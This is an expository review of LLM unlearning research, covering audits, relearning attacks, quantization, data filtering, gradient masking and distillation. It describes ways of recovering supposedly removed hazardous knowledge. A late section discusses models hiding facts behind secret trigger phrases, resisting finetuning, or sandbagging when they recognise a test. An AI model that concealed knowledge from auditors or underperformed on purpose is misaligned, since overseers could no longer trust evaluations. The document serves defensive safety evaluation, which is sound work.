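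Rewording a question makes a large difference for some unlearning methods and hardly any for others. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited models with several kinds of altered or hostile prompt. They had trained one Llama 3 model to answer "I don't know" about 30 well-known people. Its answers to plain questions had an overlap of 0.46 with the correct ones, where 1 is a complete match. Under the most effective prompts, the overlap rose to about 0.80, the same as for the original model, which shows that the refusals had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

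The same audits recovered much less about TOFU's invented authors. For a model that had unlearned ten authors with NPO, the best audit raised the overlap only from 0.26 to 0.30, compared with 0.73 before unlearning. The samples were small, with 16 to 80 questions per TOFU test. Some of the models that were supposed to have forgotten famous people also scored higher than the original model before any audit, so plain questions were enough to recover the knowledge from them.

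There is little direct evidence on whether unlearning a fact in one language removes it in others. Qin and colleagues found that edits seldom carried over to another language, but the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted did. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model unlearned on English texts will also withhold the answer in Russian, and has to test it in Russian too.

### Many samples per question

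Testers often record only the model's most probable answer, but users usually get answers chosen partly at random. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* compares a single answer with 64 sampled answers to each TOFU question. The scores are out of 100, and higher means more leakage.

| Model | One answer | 64 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 |
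| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 |

The paper's own remedy, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), trains a model against decoders used to read the removed answers from its layers. The introduction reports that PARS cuts leakage over 64 samples by 82.7%, but the table shows a fall of only about an eighth.

These figures are hard to interpret without comparing them to a model that never learned about the authors. Given 64 tries, such a model would also guess some answers correctly, such as an author's home country. RMU even scored higher than the original model, which suggests that varied guesses can score well.

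An auditor who finds no leak can still put an upper limit on the leak rate. By the calculation used for Holmen's case, the auditor can be 95% confident after 300 independent clean tries that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after n clean tries is about 3/n, so showing that a model leaks less than once in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 clean tries.

An audit that shows a leak rate of at most 1% may not be reassuring, because a service that answers 100,000 questions like those tested each day could still leak the fact up to 1,000 times a day.

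The limit also applies only to the kind of question the auditor sampled. Three hundred clean answers to "Where does Anna Berg live?" put no limit on how often the model would fill in her address on a letterhead. Asking 30 questions ten times each provides closer to 30 independent pieces of evidence about the subject as a whole than 300, because a model that leaks an answer once will tend to leak it again when asked the same question.

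Gekhman and colleagues compared sampled answers with a probe and found that even a very large sample can miss knowledge that the model holds.

### Readings of internal layers

An auditor who has the model's weights can look for the answer in the activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* explains mathematically how an answer can be present there without affecting the output. In its last step, a model multiplies an activation by a matrix to give every possible token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 5, 4 and 3.

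Suppose the activations encode a secret along some direction. If the last step converts a movement in that direction into the same change for every token, the secret can't influence the next word. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about noise, that

information about the secret in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ).

Here μ is the strength of the secret's signal along that direction, and ε measures how unevenly the last step treats the tokens. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the secret, however strong the signal is. The information in the activations depends on the signal and the noise, not on ε, so unlearning can pass every output test by changing only ε.

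The theorem proves that this can happen, and the researchers ran experiments to see whether it does. For each layer of an unlearned model, they took a copy of the model's last step and trained it as a decoder on 80% of the forgotten questions and answers, then tested it on the other 20%. They did this on TOFU, MUSE's news articles and biology questions from WMDP, with several unlearning methods. In most cases, decoders on some of the layers recovered more of the forgotten information than the models' own outputs revealed.

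When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. Near misses like this happen by chance often enough that only the averages count as evidence.

In this test, decoders that could write free text recovered more hazardous biology knowledge from models treated with RMU than from those treated with NPO or SimNPO. RMU had seemed secure when Li and colleagues attached linear probes to the model's layers and scored multiple-choice answers. But a multiple-choice probe fails as soon as unlearning disturbs the ranking of the four options, so a weak probe's failure to recover knowledge is poor evidence that the layers no longer contain it.

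The decoders train on forgotten answers, so they may learn to guess typical ones. The main experiments lack a comparison model that never learned the facts, so nobody can tell how much of the recovered material was guesswork.

### Compressing the weights

People who run a model on their own computers often compress it first, which is called quantization. Quantizing to 4 bits replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 levels and cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. This can accidentally undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that quantization restored up to 83% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

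Their explanation is that unlearning spreads tiny changes over billions of weights. Suppose two neighbouring levels are 0.0100 and 0.0108, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.010100 to 0.010102. Compression rounds both values to 0.0100, which erases the change. Only a weight already close to the midpoint between two levels will switch levels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest gap between levels is about 0.00084. Sadhu and colleagues calculate that if unlearning changes all the weights and does little harm to other knowledge, the typical change is at most about 0.0000022, some 380 times smaller than the gap.

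To make the changes last, they developed MANSU (Mechanistic-Aligned Null-Space Unlearning), which has three steps:

1. Find the ten MLP layers that contribute most to the hazardous answers.
2. Run gradient ascent on those layers only, leaving alone the weights that matter most for other knowledge.
3. Enlarge every change that is smaller than the gap between levels, so that it survives rounding.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 25%.

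| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP biology after compression | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 76.3 | not reported | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

These rebounds are much smaller than 83%. After gradient ascent, the score recovered 5 of the 50 points it had lost, and after NPO it recovered none. The largest rebound in the study was on cybersecurity questions in Qwen3-8B, where the score after SimNPO rose by 13.3 points, half of what unlearning had removed. Compression is a risk, but its size depends heavily on the method and the model.

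MANSU's changes survived compression in every comparison, and it preserved most of the model's general knowledge. But after MANSU, the model still scored 39% on biology, well above guessing, and Qwen3-8B scored 58%. Anyone could therefore still get much of the hazardous knowledge by asking. A change can survive compression without removing all the knowledge it targets.

### The relearning test

The strongest test in common use retrains the model on some of the removed facts and checks whether others return. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the test its standard form. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the correct answer, U has removed the fact only if

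I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition means that the unlearned weights would look the same, apart from chance, if the organisation had dated from 1949. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that are independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
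2. Split them at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V.
3. Unlearn all of them.
4. Finetune the model on T.
5. Ask about V.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold answers, training it on T should undo that and bring back the answers in V as well. If the facts in V are gone from the weights, training on T cannot restore them.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions: the years of 20th-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, hazardous knowledge from WMDP, and the birth years of invented people. They removed near-duplicates from WMDP because many of the original questions rely on the same information. T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with a retain term. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on the retained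 material fell by no more than 5%.

For the three sets that the model had learned in pretraining, retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of the original model's. More aggressive unlearning did not prevent this. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining still recovered the dates of events.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short finetuning run. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is close to what guessing would give. These two methods therefore seem to have removed the birthdays, but RMU did not. This supports the earlier doubts about TOFU, which also teaches invented facts by finetuning.

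### Why the test needs a comparison model

Suppose a model answers 64% of a set of hazardous questions before unlearning and 27% afterwards. The tester retrains it on T, and its accuracy on V rises to 60%. Unlearning had removed 37 points and retraining brought back 33, so

33 / 37 = 89%

of the loss has returned.

Deeb and Roger's 88% is instead the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. In this example it would be 60/64, or 94%, if retraining leaves the original at 64%. A model that regained nothing would still score 27/64, or 42%, because it would guess some answers correctly. Percentages from papers that use different formulas are therefore not comparable.

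Neither formula rules out that the model learned something useful from T. Retraining can teach it the format of the questions or the kind of option that tends to be right. If unlearning left the model unable to read questions about the subject, retraining can also repair that ability and so improve its guesses.

To measure these effects, the tester gives a comparison model that never knew the facts the same training on T and asks it the same questions about V. If the comparison model scores 28%, the other 32 points of the unlearned model's 60% must come from information in its weights. If the comparison model scores 55%, only 5 points need that explanation, and the 60% is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

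Deeb and Roger ran this control on the invented birthdays. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% after retraining. The small excess over 25% comes partly from chance and partly from reporting the best score from several training settings. No such control exists for facts like the founding of the World Health Organization, because every capable model has learned them. Unless someone trains a model without that material, the test relies on the facts being independent.

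A test also needs to find the knowledge when it is definitely present. To check this, Deeb and Roger hid invented birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. They also had the model keep other people's birthdays, so that it couldn't pass by withholding birthdays in general. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%.

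### Newer methods under the relearning test

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the same test to newer methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows percent accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining on T.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Years of events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
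| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MLP Breaking trains the MLPs so that their outputs on hazardous text are at right angles to the original outputs. Like RepSelect, CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) and MCU (Minor Component Unlearning) steer the changes away from the most prominent directions in the activations. CIR adjusts the gradients, while MCU, which Xiao and colleagues propose, adjusts the activations before computing the loss.

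In biology, the model recovered 62% of its lost performance with RMU but only 9% with the last method in the table, which also kept the MMLU score within a point of the original. On this evidence, the best methods of 2026 are much harder to reverse than those of 2024.

The final scores in the other two columns are slightly above 25%, and without a comparison model it is unclear whether the excess comes from leftover knowledge or from learning from T. The biology result also depends on the number of directions excluded. When Xiao and colleagues excluded two instead of eight, accuracy after retraining was 36.7%, a worse result than without MCU.

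Their explanation for the improvement also indicates its limits. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses along one direction is about

1 − exp(−cσ²n),

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, n is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose cσ²n is 3 for a prominent direction after a short run. Retraining has then reversed 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, it has reversed only 3%. According to the formula, 100 times as many steps would reverse 95% of that change too. Xiao and colleagues give a further argument that the gradients along such directions tend to cancel out, which would slow recovery even more. Either way, passing the test is evidence about attackers with a similar training budget, not about those with a much larger one.

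Other papers retrain the model on the forget set itself and measure how fast the knowledge returns. *BLADE* (2026) reports that such retraining weakened the unlearning achieved by both its own method and the best competitor. This result is harder to interpret because the retraining teaches the model the facts being tested, so the useful comparison is with a model retrained from scratch without them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes that comparison on TOFU. Models treated with its method, DareU, relearned the facts more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than the model retrained from scratch, so by this measure some of the removed information was still there.

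### Whether unlearning changes the right weights

In an ordinary model, nobody knows exactly which weights store a fact, so researchers can't check whether unlearning changed them. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the facts. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on texts about invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's texts change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept.

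After unlearning, they scored each weight on how it had changed, using measures such as the size of the change or whether it reversed what the texts had taught. They then computed the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forgotten groups had a higher score than one chosen randomly from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1.

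When the smaller model had to forget email addresses, SimNPO, the best ordinary method, scored 0.515. The model nearly stopped giving the addresses, even when the questions were reworded, but SimNPO's changes were hardly aimed at the weights that stored them. A comparison method that was given the location of those weights scored 0.915, which is high by design because it could change only those weights. More interestingly, the model also forgot the addresses well and kept the other people's details under this method, although it used only gradient ascent with a retain term.

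Boglioni and colleagues then finetuned each model on the details of other invented people and asked it 200 times about each forgotten person. They counted an address as leaked if it appeared in any answer. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which looks for the relevant parts of the model before changing them, leaked many addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the method that was given the information's location in the model leaked the fewest.

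This suggests that accurate targeting helps unlearning last, though it may not be necessary, since SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone and driving licence numbers. The models are also artificial, and facts in an ordinary model may not have a well-defined location. Researchers can therefore use LACUNA to compare methods, but not to prove that a particular chatbot has lost a particular fact.

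### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor without access to the model's weights can ask direct questions, reword them and take many samples. If the model gives an answer that nobody could guess, such as a private phone number, the auditor has shown that the system still holds it. If the answer never appears, the auditor can only put an upper limit on how often the model leaks it in response to the questions asked. A filter, a refusal and real removal may look the same from outside, and the company can change any of them after the audit.

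The auditor also has to look beyond the final answer. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that reason in writing, call software tools and read the results before they answer. Each test put invented personal details in just one place, either the weights, the prompt, or a store of documents or records that the agent could search. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the agent's record, including its reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

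In one test, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the final answer, but the date was still visible in the result of a database search. When the details were in the prompt or the searchable store, the agents leaked them in 22% to 86% of queries. TOFU and MUSE would not have detected these leaks, because they test only what a model has learned. Changing the weights can't delete a database record, so the leaks are not failures of unlearning, but a company can't meet a deletion request by changing the model alone.

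When the details were in the weights, none of the 20 published methods Yu and colleagues tested demonstrably removed them. Some left the details easy to elicit, some made the agent unusable, and others produced a model that did not match one retrained without the details. A method that trained the model to refuse withstood the extraction attempts, but Yu and colleagues did not count this as removal. Their auditor could see the agent's whole record, which most customers cannot.

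An auditor who has the model's weights can run every test in this section. Access to a finetuning service may be enough for the relearning test, if the company allows training on the subject. The auditor also needs a list of the facts that were supposed to be removed and, ideally, a comparison model that never learned them.

If the auditor has the original weights too, it is possible to measure what the unlearning changed. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, do this with the model's sensitivity to a set of texts. For each weight i, they calculate

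Fᵢ = the average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)² over the texts,

where L is the model's prediction error and θᵢ is the weight. Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. They compare these values before and after unlearning for hazardous texts, harmless texts on the same subject, and general texts. Ideally, only the first set of values should change much.

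On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed sensitivity by 7.1% for hazardous texts, 6.0% for related harmless texts and 0.2% for general ones. Three other methods changed it by less than 1% for all three kinds of text. Such a small change would give an auditor good reason to doubt a claim that the knowledge was thoroughly removed. But Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a large change does not prove the knowledge is gone. They label RMU partly localised and a variant of it mainly collateral damage, although the margins of error for the two methods' effects on related texts overlap.

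### Whether a model could hide what it knows

A model could pass these tests by not outputting facts that it still stores. Deeb and Roger's model with the hidden birthdays did this for particular people, and retraining exposed it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the retraining test might miss facts that were each hidden in a different part of the network, because reversing the change for T would then not reveal the facts in V.

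A developer could also train a model to answer only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. An auditor without the phrase could take thousands of samples and find nothing. Retraining on T would probably still bring the facts back, unless the model also resisted finetuning. RepNoise is meant to provide such resistance, but Deeb and Roger overcame it by trying a wider range of training settings. If a method did resist every setting, a failure to recover V could mean either that the knowledge was missing or that training was blocked. An auditor can partly check for blocked training by seeing whether the model learns T at a normal speed. If the model can't learn T, the test has not shown that any knowledge is missing.

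A more capable model might recognise a test and deliberately answer badly (sandbagging). Direct questions and sampling do little to guard against this. Retraining should work better because it rewards correct answers regardless of why the model gave wrong ones. The evidence for this comes from models that learned to hide knowledge through training on a few hundred facts, and none of the experiments tested a model that sandbagged without being trained to.

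## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training

Most unlearning methods leave knowledge in the weights, and further training can bring it back. A developer can avoid this by ensuring that the released model never stores the material. The developer can filter hazardous texts out of the training data, confine what the model learns from them to weights that are later deleted, or train a fresh model to copy the outputs of an unlearned one. All three methods take more compute than unlearning because they require a pretraining run or a large part of one.

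### Filtering the training data

A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to be cheap. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one with two stages to find text on the kind of biology that WMDP tests:

1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.
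2. **Classifier.** A small language model, finetuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous knowledge. The researchers removed those above a threshold.

The classifier used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The researchers applied it only to the last part of one model's training data. Elsewhere, they removed every pretraining document that contained two or more keywords, which was 8.4% of the total.

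Filters remove some harmless text (false positives) and leave some hazardous text in (misses). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the filter in "Deep Ignorance" caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If 1 million of 100 million documents were hazardous, a filter with these rates would remove 980,000 of them along with about 1.25 million harmless ones, and would miss 20,000.

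The false positives are mostly texts close to the subject, which a biologist would want the model to learn. Missed texts may matter more as models improve, because better models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents.

### How much filtering achieves

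O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they compared the probability the model assigned to each option without showing it the options together.

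The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the second test, with no measurable loss of general knowledge or common sense. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones.

The researchers further finetuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models that had undergone unlearning. Even finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

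This is the best evidence for filtering, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good hazardous texts to be harder to obtain than computing power, but they did not test this.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on generated test documents but was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining dataset, so they used a much smaller finetuned classifier. When they added Sonnet as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents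 differ too much from the generated ones.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. Anthropic disclosed only that the model was of "medium" size, and the researchers did not test whether finetuning restored the knowledge. The unfiltered model also knew little about the subject, so the result is a weak guide to filtering a more capable one.

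### Filtering individual tokens

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier labelled each token, and during training they either ignored the model's errors on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

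Restoring the knowledge was much easier than the figure of 7,000 suggests. Finetuning the largest placeholder model back to the unfiltered model's level took 13 times as many tokens as for a model treated with RMU, while a model trained with document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites this work and "Deep Ignorance" as showing that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more compute to undo, which overstates Rathi and Radford's result.

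When the classifier was fairly accurate, even a small increase in its rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text can compensate, but the model then learns other material somewhat less well.

A model that knows nothing about a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the placeholder models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

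Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but can be rude without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

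### Confining knowledge to removable weights

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead choose which part of the network each text can change. They multiply the gradients by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, where a zero blocks the change. LACUNA, the test that stored invented people's details in known weights, used a similar restriction.

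Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they took five steps:

1. **Reserve some weights.** In each layer, they set aside 64 of the 4,096 MLP units and one of the 32 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention.
2. **Train on biology.** The whole model processes a text labelled as biology, but training changes only the reserved weights.
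3. **Train without the reserved weights.** For some of the texts labelled as other subjects, they set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. **Train normally on everything else.** These texts can change any weight.
5. **Delete.** After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

If g is the gradient and η the step size, the second step makes the changes

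reserved weights: −ηg; all other weights: 0.

Biology texts that the classifier misses enter training in the fourth step. The model would learn from them as from any other text under filtering, but under masking the reserved weights already handle biology, so they absorb most of what these texts teach. Gradient measurements support this explanation, since unlabelled texts on the target subject mainly changed the reserved weights.

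To measure how much escapes, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

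965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%.

Leakage is 100% by definition for filtering. With masking, leakage stayed at or below about 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. But Spanish is much easier to separate from English than virology is from medicine.

The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic, although the model had only 254 million parameters. The researchers compared masking with two filters, one that removed only biology and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first three columns show how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same performance. A higher figure means that more capability was lost, which is the aim for biology but not for the other subjects. The last column gives the number of finetuning steps needed to restore the biology knowledge.

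| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Steps to restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Broad filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models were trained on more text about other subjects in the time saved. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more related science than the broad filter, but it was no harder to reverse. After RMU, biology knowledge came back in only 50 steps.

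### One model with several access levels

The model before deletion could serve approved users, but masking had left it with a poor knowledge of biology. By the same measure, its knowledge matched that of a model trained normally on biology with 85% less compute. Looser masking reduced this loss to 30%, but the model then retained more biology after deletion.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each layer for each restricted subject and train it mainly on texts about that subject. The company can then switch modules on or off for different users. Their main test covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

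A single training run produced five versions of the model, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the versions with modules switched off performed much like filtered models. When the researchers labelled only part of the restricted text, switching off modules removed far more knowledge than filtering did. However, they tested whether the knowledge came back by finetuning on only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with the 305 million in "Deep Ignorance", so their results are little evidence of whether a determined attacker could recover it.

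### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that knowledge hidden in the teacher may not pass to the student.

Researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, each with 100 million parameters. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, and trained a new model with random weights to do the same. Both matched those outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers finetuned the models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new one learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

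The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it can't acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights without affecting those outputs. It can still learn anything the outputs reveal. Distillation made the results of all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, harder to reverse, but it helped less when the initial unlearning had gone badly. After RMU, a teacher meant to lose multiplication and division still solved 6.8% of those problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

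A fresh student needs roughly a new pretraining run. To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

W_start = (1 − α)W_unlearned + αβN.

N is a set of random weights and β sets their size. The copy is undamaged when α is 0, and it is a fresh model when α and β are both 1. They then distilled the unlearned model into this copy until the copy recovered at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the material to keep, or had gone through the pretraining data once.

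At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. Producing it took 60–80% as much compute as that retraining, not counting the compute used to train the original model. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. On Gemma 2 2B, the method made the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests harder to restore, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

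### Facts from a prompt or a search

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models treated with circuit breaking resisted this attack, but no defence withstood finetuning combined with the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same weakness, and distillation would not prevent it either.

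How much this helps an attacker depends on what they can find. Someone who can find a dangerous paper can read it without a model, though the model may explain it or adapt its methods to their equipment. On a hosted service, a company can use this weakness by connecting the model to a restricted database for approved researchers only.

### Reconstruction from harmless knowledge

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning can't be a complete safeguard, particularly for knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Part of the difficulty is the deep unlearning problem on a much larger scale, because a filter could remove every paper that describes a dangerous step and still leave the textbooks from which a capable model could derive it.

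Nobody knows how often this happens in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an unanswered question, and notes that models can infer general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. The filtering experiments don't answer it, because multiple-choice questions mostly test recall. The largest filtered model of known size also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a stronger model can draw more conclusions from the same textbooks.

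### Choosing the targets in advance

Filtering and masking both require a list of hazardous subjects before pretraining begins. With distillation, developers can choose the subjects later, after training the original model but before training the student. None of the three methods is a quick way to remove a newly discovered danger, or Anna Berg's address, from a released model.

Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could train a filtered model first and add the missing subject later for approved users. Deciding what to filter is harder than adding knowledge later, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

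Governments could also choose what to filter for political reasons. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering can suppress any subject and that manipulating public data could affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading AI companies use basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI said it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). But outsiders can seldom judge the result from such statements. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in August 2026, criticizes developers for often not reporting how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it.

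The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and later finetuning on them improved some of its dual-use abilities. The study of protein models points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering. Telling how much the filtering achieved would take a comparison model trained without it.

The experiments on masking, modules and distillation used research models. They don't show that any company uses these methods in its products.

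### Comparison with unlearning

| | Filtering | Masking or modules | Distillation after unlearning | Unlearning alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cost** | Under 1% extra for the classifier in one study, but a new pretraining run for each set of targets | About 5% extra computing for masking in one test; one run can serve several versions | 60–80% of a retraining run in small tests, plus the original model | A short finetuning run |
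| **When to choose targets** | Before pretraining | Before pretraining | Before distillation | At any time |
| **Main damage** | Loss of harmless text near the subject | Some loss in related subjects and slower learning | Whatever the teacher lost, plus losses from too little distillation | Often severe loss near the subject |
| **Evidence of lasting removal** | Strongest, with heavy finetuning of 6.9-billion-parameter models | Promising, but from small models or light finetuning | Good in small artificial tests, mixed on WMDP | Most methods fail relearning tests, though the best recent ones do much better |

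Developers who plan to release a model's weights have the strongest reason to filter its training data, because they can't recall the copies. Unlearning can add protection to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering combined with circuit breaking withstood a wider range of attacks than either method alone. For a model that already exists, unlearning costs much less than retraining on filtered data, and distillation is worth considering if the company already plans to make a smaller version.
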